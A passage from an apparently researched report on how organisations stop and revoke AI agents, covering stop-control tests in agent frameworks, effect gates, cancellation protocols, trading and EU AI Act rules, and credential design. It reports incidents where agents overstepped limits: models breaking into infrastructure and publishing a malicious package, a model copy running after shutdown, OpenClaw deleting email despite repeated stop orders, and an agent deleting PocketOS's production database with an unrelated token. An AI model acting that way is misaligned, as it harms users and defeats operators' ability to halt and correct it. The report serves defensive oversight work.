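When an incident is discovered eight months later, there may be no running agent to stop, and most short-lived credentials will have expired. Responders would have to look for anything the agent left on other people's systems, and the logs may no longer go back far enough. In one of the four incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Ending the test wouldn't have removed the package from the repository or from the computers of anyone who had installed it.

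In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The four incidents weaken that claim, since Anthropic itself judged the models' behaviour in them to be misaligned, meaning at odds with what it intended. However, it found no attempt at concealment, and a configuration error is easier to correct than a model's tendency to look for a way out. The problem isn't confined to one company's methods, since Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

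### How much of this applies to an ordinary business?

The agents at Hugging Face were in systems that its customers were using, so its experience applies fairly directly to other companies that an outside agent might attack. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic applies less directly because their agents were taking hacking tests, often with safeguards turned off, and some had tasks that may have been impossible.

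The refund agent is much less likely to behave like this. OpenAI repeated part of the test with the instructions and surrounding software its customers get, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs examined. These experiments were preliminary and covered only one kind of task, but they are good evidence against using the July incident to estimate how often a business's agents will go wrong.

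The difficulties of removal apply more readily to other agents, because most didn't depend on hacking skill. OpenAI's test runs had a shared credential, as the refund agent does. Its on-call staff found what was causing an alert but didn't stop it, and a copy of the model kept running after everyone thought the whole family was off. Any of these problems could arise with an unskilled agent that had a bug.

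OpenAI was also unusually well equipped to deal with them. It could read the models' written reasoning as well as see their actions, and it could block access to the models themselves. A shop that rents a model from a supplier would need the supplier's help to read that reasoning or block access to the model. But the shop has only one refund agent and two sub-agents to find, rather than 1,200.

The two cases differ most in how much disruption stopping causes. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products, so it could shut down tests and pause research for weeks without breaking anything the public relied on. It could also manage without its package server. The shop depends on its payment provider, and its customers will notice within a day or two if refunds stop. Its staff will therefore be under more pressure to explain an alert away than OpenAI's were on 27 June.

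A version of the 30-minute rule could help the shop if the pause only holds the payment queue. If every unexplained alert led to cancelling the shared payment key, staff would probably stop following the rule after one or two false alarms.

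## Do the stop controls in agent software stop the work?

OpenAI could shut down the machines that ran its agents, but a business usually depends on whatever stop control comes with its agent software. In February 2026, one user found that the stop control in her software didn't work from her phone.

Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions through a chat app. She asked it to check an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting email in bulk. In a screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, she asked at 6:00 PM what was going on and over the next three minutes wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. According to Tom's Hardware, she ran to the computer and killed the processes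 there.

Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Her small test inbox had never triggered compaction, but her real one did. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered that it did and had violated it. That is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction. The agent also wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

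### Instructions and controls

Yue's request to wait was text for the model to read, so it worked only as long as the text was still there and the model followed it. A control outside the model, such as a rule in the email software that blocks deletions without approval, doesn't depend on what the model remembers.

OpenClaw accepts instructions and stop orders in the same chat window, which makes them easy to confuse. Some phrases, sent alone, abort the run. Version 2026.2.24, whose number suggests a release within days of the incident, added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to these phrases, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *FAQ* lists all three of Yue's phrases as stop orders. Some shorter phrase may already have worked that evening, but she had no obvious way of knowing which.

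By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model as guidance for its next step, so a user who writes "please leave the rest of my email alone" is relying on the model to comply. Programs that the agent has started in the background need a separate instruction to stop. The FAQ tells users to ask the agent to end them, which relies on the same agent the user may be trying to stop.

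### Testing the controls without a model

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that calls the model, runs the tools it requests and keeps track of the work. Frameworks typically have controls that pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel the run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls stop the work in six widely used open-source frameworks.

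Khan tested four promises that an operator might reasonably read into the controls:

- While a run waits for approval, none of the actions under its control takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When the run resumes, no action happens twice.
- After the software reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

Khan inferred what the controls should do from their names and documentation, and the frameworks' makers don't formally guarantee any of it. A failure may therefore be a deliberate design choice rather than a bug, though the result is the same for the person pressing "reject".

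Each test was a tiny program with fixed steps and no language model, so any failure had to come from how the framework ran the steps rather than from a model's randomness. Actions in the program wrote a line to a log at the point where a real action would become irreversible. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

| Framework | Action goes ahead during an approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action finishes after cancellation | Action finishes after a timeout |
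|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | With some tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | With some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | With some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | With some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the timeout report comes only afterwards |

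LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so a rejection comes too late to stop it.

### How an action gets past a pause

A model can request several actions in one step, and many frameworks run them at the same time to finish sooner. Suppose the refund agent requests a $900 refund, which needs a manager's approval, and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way, which needs no approval. The framework holds the refund but sends the email before it is ready to accept the manager's answer, so even an immediate rejection comes after the customer has been promised the money.

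Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval point. During the pause for approval, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval ran. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval ran, and neither did any of the 331 actions on parallel branches that were due in a later step. In LangGraph, the shop could therefore solve the email problem by putting the email after the refund's approval too.

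LangGraph can repeat actions because it restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. If a step sent an email before pausing for approval, it sends the email again when it resumes. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by saving finished work.

### How cancelled work finishes later

A framework often runs a tool on a separate thread, a part of the program that works alongside the rest. When the operator cancels, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run is over. But the thread keeps running, so a refund can go through seconds after the screen shows that the run has ended. Timeouts can fail in the same way.

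In Khan's tests, Python tools written so that the framework can interrupt them stopped cleanly. The equivalent JavaScript tool did not, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt that kind of work. Two tools that do the same job can therefore respond differently to the same cancel button, and the operator can't see which kind is running. OpenAI's framework avoids part of the problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

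Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that keeps long jobs running through crashes and that developers often recommend for such problems. It prevented the repeated actions, but an action alongside an approval still went ahead, and some tools still finished after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation contains no guarantee against either of these problems.

### How often models trigger the problem

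The tests without a model show what can go wrong but not how often a model would cause it. Khan therefore ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks, for 1,200 runs in all. In 215 of them, an action took effect during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 |

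The figures, including the total of about 18%, measure how often the models requested the risky combination. They don't estimate how often working agents get past an approval, because Khan chose three tasks that tended to trigger the problem. Khan also built the workflow with the approval on one branch and the important action on another, so the action went ahead every time a model made such a request.

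Results on more natural tasks were more reassuring. Khan ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a set of retail and airline customer service tasks written by other researchers. Over 431 turns in which the models used tools, they usually looked things up first and then made changes one at a time. In the 71 turns that included a change, neither model combined a change with a harmless look-up, the combination that caused the failures in the live test. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 turns that included a change, while Claude never did so.

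This behavior may depend on the task. Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying colleagues, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and sending a message are also independent actions, so the shop can't count on its agent doing one and then the other, particularly after a change of model.

Khan found 13 public reports of related failures in places where developers report bugs. Six were about repeated work, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. None of the five approval reports described an action taking effect while someone was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own tests. People might not notice such a failure, or might blame the tool.

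Khan, an independent researcher, worked alone and also designed the proposed remedy. The tests that don't use a model should be easy for others to check, since they give the same result each time and need no paid service. They cover particular releases from 2026, and later versions may behave differently.

### How an effect gate works

Khan's remedy is an effect gate, a checkpoint outside the agent that every action on the outside world must pass. The gate, called SoundGate, runs as a separate program. A short piece of code around each tool asks the gate for permission and performs the action only if the gate releases it. Each request has a label for the run and another for the action, such as "refund for order 1047". The gate applies its rules in a fixed order:

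1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still has all its faults, but they now produce requests instead of actions. The first rule denies requests from a thread that is still active after its run has ended, and the second denies a restarted step's request to send its email again.

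This works only if the labels are right. If the agent's software gives every attempt a new label, the gate can't detect a repeat. If two different refunds share a label, the gate blocks the second, which is annoying but safer than paying the same refund twice.

When every action went through the gate, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. Khan also tested whether the gate blocked legitimate work, using 20 retail tasks from τ-bench with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 changes that GPT-4o requested. It delayed each change by a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, while a whole task took more than half a minute. Saving every decision to disk, so that the gate keeps its record of refusals after a crash, raises the typical delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still far less time than a person will take to decide.

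This depends on every action going through the gate. The code around each tool is only about 20 lines, but someone has to find every tool that can change anything, and the agent can use any tool they miss without restriction. Khan tested a backstop in which the operating system blocks all network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error that somebody will probably notice. Tools that act through shared files need further restrictions. The gate must also be running, because no action can go ahead without it.

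The gate can't recall an action it has released, so its position matters. If the shop put the gate between the refund agent and the payment queue, it would already have released all 40 refunds by the time anyone cancelled the run. To stop them, the gate would have to check each payment as it leaves the queue.

### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

Agents also start work on other companies' systems, where the company running the agent can't install its own controls. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Support for cancellation is optional in the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Where it exists, the program that made a request can send a notice identifying the request to cancel.

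A cancellation notice doesn't force anything to stop. In the official Ruby toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a long-running tool has to check whether a cancellation has arrived. If the tool finishes after the server has registered the cancellation, the server withholds the reply. A refund tool that never checks could therefore pay the customer without the server sending a reply, so the lack of a reply after a cancellation doesn't mean that the refund failed.

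The same version of the standard added support for longer jobs as an experimental feature. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) gives each job an identifier that a program can use to check on it and collect the result later. A subsequent extension to the protocol includes a cancel request for such jobs. According to Zhu and Wang, this request changes the job's recorded status, but the underlying work may take longer to stop. They note that A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, likewise guarantees only an attempt to cancel.

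Zhu and Wang consider this limit necessary, because a remote job may already have done something irreversible by the time the cancellation request arrives. A responder who sees "cancelled" next to a refund still needs to check whether the money went out.

### Proving that the work has ceased

Work that is already queued, scheduled or handed to another system when the stop order comes is called in-flight work. It can continue even after a responder has seen all three of these signs:

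| Sign | What it establishes | What could still happen at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation receipt | A service accepted the request or tried to act on it | The payment program pays refunds it accepted earlier |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | A refund prepared earlier goes through without another check of the token |
| Ended process | One program has stopped | A sub-agent or the nightly job continues |

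Zhu and Wang propose a stricter standard, authorization quiescence. It requires that the withdrawn authority can cause no further action, and that the responder can account for everything that authority set in motion before the block took effect. Work under other authority may continue.

Suppose a shop's payment program pays refunds approved by either a software agent or staff at the returns desk, and its queue holds 40 from the agent and 12 from staff. Stopping the program would delay the 12 valid refunds, while leaving it running would pay the agent's 40. The shop needs a record of who authorised each refund so that it can block the agent's and pay the rest.

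A refund might have two approvals, one from the agent and one from a clerk. If the shop's rules require only one, the clerk's approval is enough to keep the refund, but someone must check that this approval is still valid and record that the refund now depends on it. The amount and the recipient must stay the same. If the rules require both approvals, the refund stops when the agent's is lost.

In Zhu and Wang's method, the responder first withdraws the agent's authority at its source, so that the agent can't start or delegate anything new. The responder then blocks each point where an action becomes final, such as the payment program. The order matters because refunds can still go out between the two steps. Finally, the responder matches every item that one system sent with a record of what happened to it at the next system.

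Checking that each system's list is empty doesn't confirm that the work has stopped, because a refund may have left the agent's outgoing list without yet reaching the payment program's list. Both systems would then correctly report empty lists while the refund was still in transit.

For the refund queue, the three verdicts that Zhu and Wang allow would work like this:

| What the shop finds | Has the agent's work stopped? |
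|---|---|
| The block is in place; 6 refunds went out before it and the payment program has refused the other 34 | Yes |
| One of the 40 is still waiting and the payment program would accept it | No |
| The records cover 38 of the 40, and the payment program's log has a gap | Cannot tell |

If the shop finds both a live refund and a gap in the log, the answer is "no", because one known problem is enough. A "yes" means only that the agent's authority can't produce any more payments in the systems the shop checked, and it doesn't undo the six payments.

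### What the 17 tests can show

Zhu and Wang built a small version of their method and tested it on 17 scenarios, specifying the correct outcome for each beforehand. All 17 results matched those outcomes. In the most informative group, a worker program scheduled an action before the stop order and attempted it afterwards.

The action went ahead in both tests that relied on cancellation alone. It also went ahead in a test where the authority was withdrawn at its source but there was no block at the point of action. With the block added, the software refused the action in two tests, and also refused it after a restart and when a program was working from outdated information. Because the action was the same each time, this is good evidence that the block stopped it.

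Zhu and Wang chose the scenarios and wrote the software, so the suite's 17 correct outcomes show only that the software followed their rules in situations they had thought of. The actions were entries in a local file, with no network, cloud service or payment involved. A second program, written separately, accepted the records of all 17 tests and rejected 44 versions altered to break the rules. This check makes a simple programming mistake less likely, but it doesn't establish whether a payment company would supply the evidence the method needs. Both researchers are affiliated with universities and with the company Accentrust.

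Liu and colleagues used real files and databases in their experiment on lost revocations. When they repeated it with different access-control software on a single machine, every action assigned to the disconnected part again went through, so their original gateway software is less likely to have caused the failure.

They also found that a second delivery route doesn't automatically repair a lost revocation. Once the first receiver acknowledged the notice, the sender stopped counting it as waiting for delivery, so the second route had nothing to collect. For high-impact work, they suggest pausing new tool calls until every gateway confirms the revocation. No outside team appears to have repeated their tests, Khan's, or Zhu and Wang's.

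In Liu and colleagues' system, late confirmation of a block never erases the record of an action carried out before it. If a shop orders a block at 14:00 and the payment program confirms it at 15:00, staff still have to check every refund paid in that hour.

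## Who must be able to switch an automated system off, and are they ready?

Most businesses can run an agent without Khan's effect gate or Zhu and Wang's block. Trading firms have less choice, because for more than a decade regulators have required them to control automated orders.

### Limits and cancellation in automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through them. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also catch likely mistakes, such as orders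 of unreasonable size or duplicate orders.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can assign some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is also a registered broker, and it remains responsible for the checks it assigns. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a spending limit that neither the agent nor its vendor could raise.

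The rule doesn't mention a kill switch. A limit can stop an order before anybody notices a problem, but only if the order looks wrong. If the refund agent pays $40 each to customers who should get nothing, every payment is an ordinary size and goes to a different person, so only a cap on total refunds would stop it.

US brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify annually that the controls comply with the market access rule. *Market Access Rule*, from the US broker regulator FINRA, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router malfunctioned for 45 minutes, so a legal duty to have a control is weak evidence that the control exists.

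The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue they are connected to (Article 12, *Kill functionality*). These include orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The shop needed the same kind of record for its payment queue. But Article 12 doesn't cover completed trades, which caused Knight's loss.

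In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told trading firms that they don't need a single button that cancels everything. A firm with several trading systems can combine switches and written procedures, as long as one decision is enough to immediately withdraw all orders or any chosen subset. ESMA also wants the procedures to limit the risk of disrupting the market.

Software companies have built products to meet this requirement. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a page where users can cancel orders by trader, account, algorithm or other categories. The software asks for confirmation, and CQG tells users to review their choices with special care. Cancelling a narrow set of orders disrupts less legitimate business, but it can miss harmful orders if the user picks the wrong category.

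The European Commission requires an annual self-assessment and stress tests. The tests must show that the kill function and other controls can cope with a surge in orders or a market under stress.

A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must be able to monitor their orders and automatically block or cancel orders sent under its trading code. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to have a kill function too. A venue uses it when a member can't delete its own orders and asks for help, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator orders a suspension. If a trading firm's own switch fails, the venue still has one, but the shop has no such backup unless its payment provider agrees to supply it.

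### Exit plans for technology suppliers

Firms can sometimes cancel orders in seconds but may need months to leave a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. Their plans must identify alternatives and explain how to move the service and its data. Firms must document the plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically.

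DORA requires contracts for these services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running, but it doesn't set a maximum time for leaving or prescribe a single form of test. A transition period helps when a supplier is failing or the firm wants better terms, but it helps much less when the service itself is doing harm. A bank whose agent is making wrong payments needs a fallback it can use the same day, such as staff who still know how to make the payments themselves.

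### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act's duties to stop a system also apply outside finance, but mainly to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For an agent that pays refunds, a safe state would presumably mean that no refund is left half finished. The article covers the AI system itself, not its API keys or queued payments.

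Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal only prevents further supply, whereas a recall applies to systems that customers already have and involves getting them returned, taking them out of service or disabling them.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to act if they have reason to think that using a system according to its instructions may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must suspend its use without waiting for the provider to act, and inform the provider and the authorities.

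None of these three duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Used for a purpose that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
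| Already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Already in use by that date and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exception for existing systems matters because agents that have been running for years are often the hardest to remove. A company could keep an old recruitment agent without a stop button as long as its design stays much the same. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop may never have these duties.

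The European Union has also empowered its AI Office to supervise many systems that come from the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on, and the office can have a system withdrawn or recalled. When a national authority asks it to act, the office should say within four months whether it intends to. That may be fast enough for a defective product, but it is too slow to help a responder during an incident.

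### Government guidance on agents

Official guidance arrived sooner than the law. In May, CISA (2026) and its partner agencies released guidance on agentic AI, written with the Australian Signals Directorate. It recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and have their systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. Where systems do this, deleting the refund agent's entry would be one way to revoke its access, but an outside payment provider wouldn't consult the shop's registry.

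The guidance also calls for credentials that expire when a job is complete, and for automatic restrictions on an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. People should be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its actions afterwards.

The agencies' advice on interrupting agents is mainly for developers, and their advice on testing incident response is mainly for companies that sell or operate agents. A shop that buys an agent therefore depends on its supplier for a way to interrupt the agent, but has to arrange the incident response tests itself. Before signing a contract, the shop would do well to ask for a demonstration of the stop control.

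The guidance has no section on retiring an agent and sets no time limit for emergency revocation, so an organisation that needed two days to cut off an agent could arguably still be following it. The certificate industry's 24-hour rule was hard to meet, but it was clear to everyone that DigiCert had missed it. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again mentioned mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents "where necessary".

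NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) followed in October. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it says they may also apply to companies that use such agents. It recommends having ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and a written policy for responding to particular scenarios. It also recommends that staff run drills, and that they strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.

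It also recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel would have helped Hugging Face in July only if the company had known whose agents were in its systems.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because an outsider gave those instructions. The distinction is more useful in a later investigation, when the organization must decide what to fix, than in the first response.

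### Who can cut off what

The power to stop an agent is usually split between several companies. For the refund agent, there are four:

| Who acts | What it can cut off alone | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The agent's program, its sub-agents, the nightly job and the payment queue | Payments that have already left the queue, and any use of a copied key until the payment provider refuses it |
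| The model provider | The model's answers to the shop's account | Queued refunds, the nightly job and every credential |
| The identity provider | New access tokens, and existing ones where the receiving service checks for revocation | The payment key, which it didn't issue, and tokens that services check only by signature |
| The payment provider | Every payment made with the key | The agent's access to customer data and its emails to customers |

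The shop can do the most, and it is the only one of the four likely to know that a refund is wrong. The payment provider sees a valid key and a reasonable amount. The model provider may see the complaint and the agent's decision, but it probably doesn't know the shop's refund policy well enough to judge the refund.

A model provider that cuts off a customer can cause an outage, because a sub-agent may be halfway through a message and the customer's other programs may use the same account. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having this kind of influence over its operations, but a customer whose own controls had failed would welcome it.

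Blocking an agent at the service it acts on protects only that service. OpenAI's agents, for example, kept running after Hugging Face shut them out. But unlike blocks elsewhere, a block at the service works no matter who is sending the requests, including an intruder with a copied key.

The shop could copy the arrangement between trading firms and venues by asking its payment provider for an emergency hold on refunds. The shop and the provider would need to agree in advance who can request the hold and how that person proves their identity, preferably without logging in to a system that the agent might have disrupted. They should also check that somebody answers requests at weekends.

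An organisation that can stop an agent may still let it run. OpenAI ran its agents, owned the model and controlled the machines, yet its on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. A shop that has to coordinate four companies needs one named person who can order a stop, and a deputy for when that person is away.

### Withdrawing an agent's legal authority

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. A principal can usually withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract and the principal then owes damages. But a deal the agent makes afterwards may still bind the principal if the other party reasonably believes the agent still has authority because nobody has told them otherwise.

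These rules don't fit software neatly because it isn't a person, but courts and tribunals can still hold a company responsible for what its software does. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

*Law at the Speed of AI* also separates technical authorisation from legal authority. Existing protocols can establish that a system authorised an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so.

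An agent's technical access and legal authority can end at different times. If the shop's director withdraws the refund agent's authority, the agent's credentials still work until an engineer revokes them. Conversely, if engineers cut off all access for another agent that orders packaging, the supplier may still deliver an order the agent placed that morning, and the shop may have to pay for it. The shop should therefore tell suppliers when the agent's authority ended and ask which of its orders are outstanding.

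Neither kind of revocation reverses what an agent has already done. The gym customer an AI assistant removed from a waiting list would still have lost their place.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. Published incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and do things nobody can undo, so a company should expect this kind of harm even if it couldn't have predicted the exact mistake. It must then weigh the cost of a precaution against how serious the harm could be when an agent acts at scale without human review.

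This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on a new AI law. However, the paper proposes its own system for registering and controlling agents, and a strict reading of directors' duties helps justify that system. The cases it cites on foreseeable harm are also mostly about people and ordinary products.

A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November may test part of the argument. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading statements about safety. A ruling would concern an AI developer, so it might do little to clarify what a shop owes its customers.

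### How ready are organisations?

There is much less evidence about readiness than about what organisations ought to do. In September, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reported that those firms said the incidents had affected their business or customers. "Gone rogue" could describe anything from a badly worded email to a deleted database. The figure also doesn't show whether the firms could stop their agents or how long it took. Other surveys come from companies that sell controls for agents, and alarming results help their sales.

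*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by academic researchers, is more useful because it examines products instead of asking customers for their impressions. It covers 30 prominent agents and draws on public information and correspondence with their developers. For several agents, the researchers found no documented way to stop them while they were working. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Undocumented controls may exist, and products change quickly. But a stop control may be of little use to a responder who can't find the instructions for it.

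Some organisations also have agents that nobody approved. *Law at the Speed of AI* states that most organisations have them, often without their directors' knowledge, though this is the authors' understanding rather than a measurement. A firm can't include these agents in its shutdown plans if it doesn't know they exist.

The best evidence comes from cases where organisations had to revoke credentials, such as DigiCert's certificates or the exposed website keys that Demir and colleagues tracked. In both cases, many organisations failed to act promptly. Neither case involved agents, but both required organisations to find a credential and replace it without breaking other services, as revoking an agent's access would.

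What organisations report about their own systems can be wrong. Some federal agencies told CISA that they had fixed Cisco firewalls that were still vulnerable, even though they were answering a mandatory order rather than a voluntary survey. The shop's manager could sincerely say that the refund agent has an off switch, but that wouldn't show that it works. A better question is how long the last drill took, from the order to stop until the payment provider refused the agent's key.

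## Which design choices keep an AI agent removable?

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. When a credential didn't work, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It used an API token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they appeared to be lost too.

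Nobody at PocketOS could have revoked the token in nine seconds. Even OpenAI's newest stop control can take 35 seconds after someone decides to use it, and nobody at PocketOS knew the agent needed to be stopped. Fast removal limits how long the harm lasts, but the harm in the first few seconds depends on what the agent can reach.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answers that narrower tokens existed but the set-up process didn't make the choice clear. PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. Customers could limit a token to one project or one environment, such as testing, but Abdelwahab lists no token that could only manage web addresses, apart from access granted through OAuth. Even a token limited to the production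 project could probably have deleted the production database.

### A separate identity for each agent

When an agent works through an employee's account, a responder can't disable it without locking out the employee, and the logs don't show which of them did what. South recommends tokens that name both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. A responder can then disable the agent alone and search the logs for everything it did.

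*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, finds that standards bodies mostly treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity. SPIFFE, an existing system, automatically issues short-lived identity documents to such programs. South notes that this approach is limited because SPIFFE relies on the organisation's control of the machines to verify a program's identity, and an outside company cannot see those machines.

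Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, similarly conclude that programs routinely have separate identities within single organisations, but that a program's identity seldom shows which person it is working for. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, for example, an administrator can trace every call to the agent's role but not to the person who asked for the work. They cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

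Each identity adds administrative work, because someone has to create, review and retire it. Surapani and colleagues warn that a burdensome process encourages staff to run agents without registering them, and recommend making the approved route the easier one.

### Credentials the agent can't pick up or keep

Giving the agent its own identity would not alone have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent used a credential that belonged to something else. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes vaults that store credentials away from the agent's code, so that the agent never handles them directly. It also finds that many agent frameworks still tell developers to keep API keys unencrypted in a program's settings. A draft standard by Sweeney similarly hides the underlying OAuth tokens from the agent, as a vault would.

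Another defence ties the token to a cryptographic key. The program has to sign each request with the key, so a copied token is useless by itself. This protects less if the key is in a file next to the token, so *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping each agent's keys in hardware that won't export them, with a different key for every service. That would make it much easier to know that no copies of the keys exist, but the proposal is new and outside services would have to support it.

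Narrow permissions are hard to write. Surapani and colleagues point out that a standard permission to send email doesn't specify the recipients, the task or the number of messages. They favour issuing authority only when a particular action needs it. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol supports part of this by letting a program start with few permissions and request more when a service refuses it. This slows the agent, and somebody has to write the rules for granting the extra permissions.

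Time limits also suit agents less well than people, because a fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes. South suggests limiting the number of operations as well. If the refund agent's credential allowed 20 refunds, the shop could pay at most 20 before someone renewed the credential, even if it revoked access late. At PocketOS, a single operation did the damage, so only a narrower permission would have helped.

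### Credentials that lapse when the parent stops

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a way to cut off sub-agents without contacting them or the services they use. The agent that started them, called the parent, signs a short message every ten seconds. This message, the heartbeat, contains the number of the current ten-second period. A sub-agent sends the latest heartbeat with each request, and the service checks that:

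- the heartbeat is at most three periods old
- the parent really signed it
- the sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent
- the sub-agent signed the request with its own key

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the key that verifies the parent's signature. To revoke access, staff stop the parent. Its heartbeats end, and within seconds the last one is too old for the service to accept. Staff don't have to send a revocation notice, which could get lost as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

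Let *W* be the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* the interval between heartbeats and *ε* the largest difference between the clocks. The residual access time is then at most

*R* = *W* + *h* + *ε*

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and a ten-second interval, this comes to 40 seconds plus any clock error. A service whose clock is 30 seconds behind would accept requests for up to 70 seconds.

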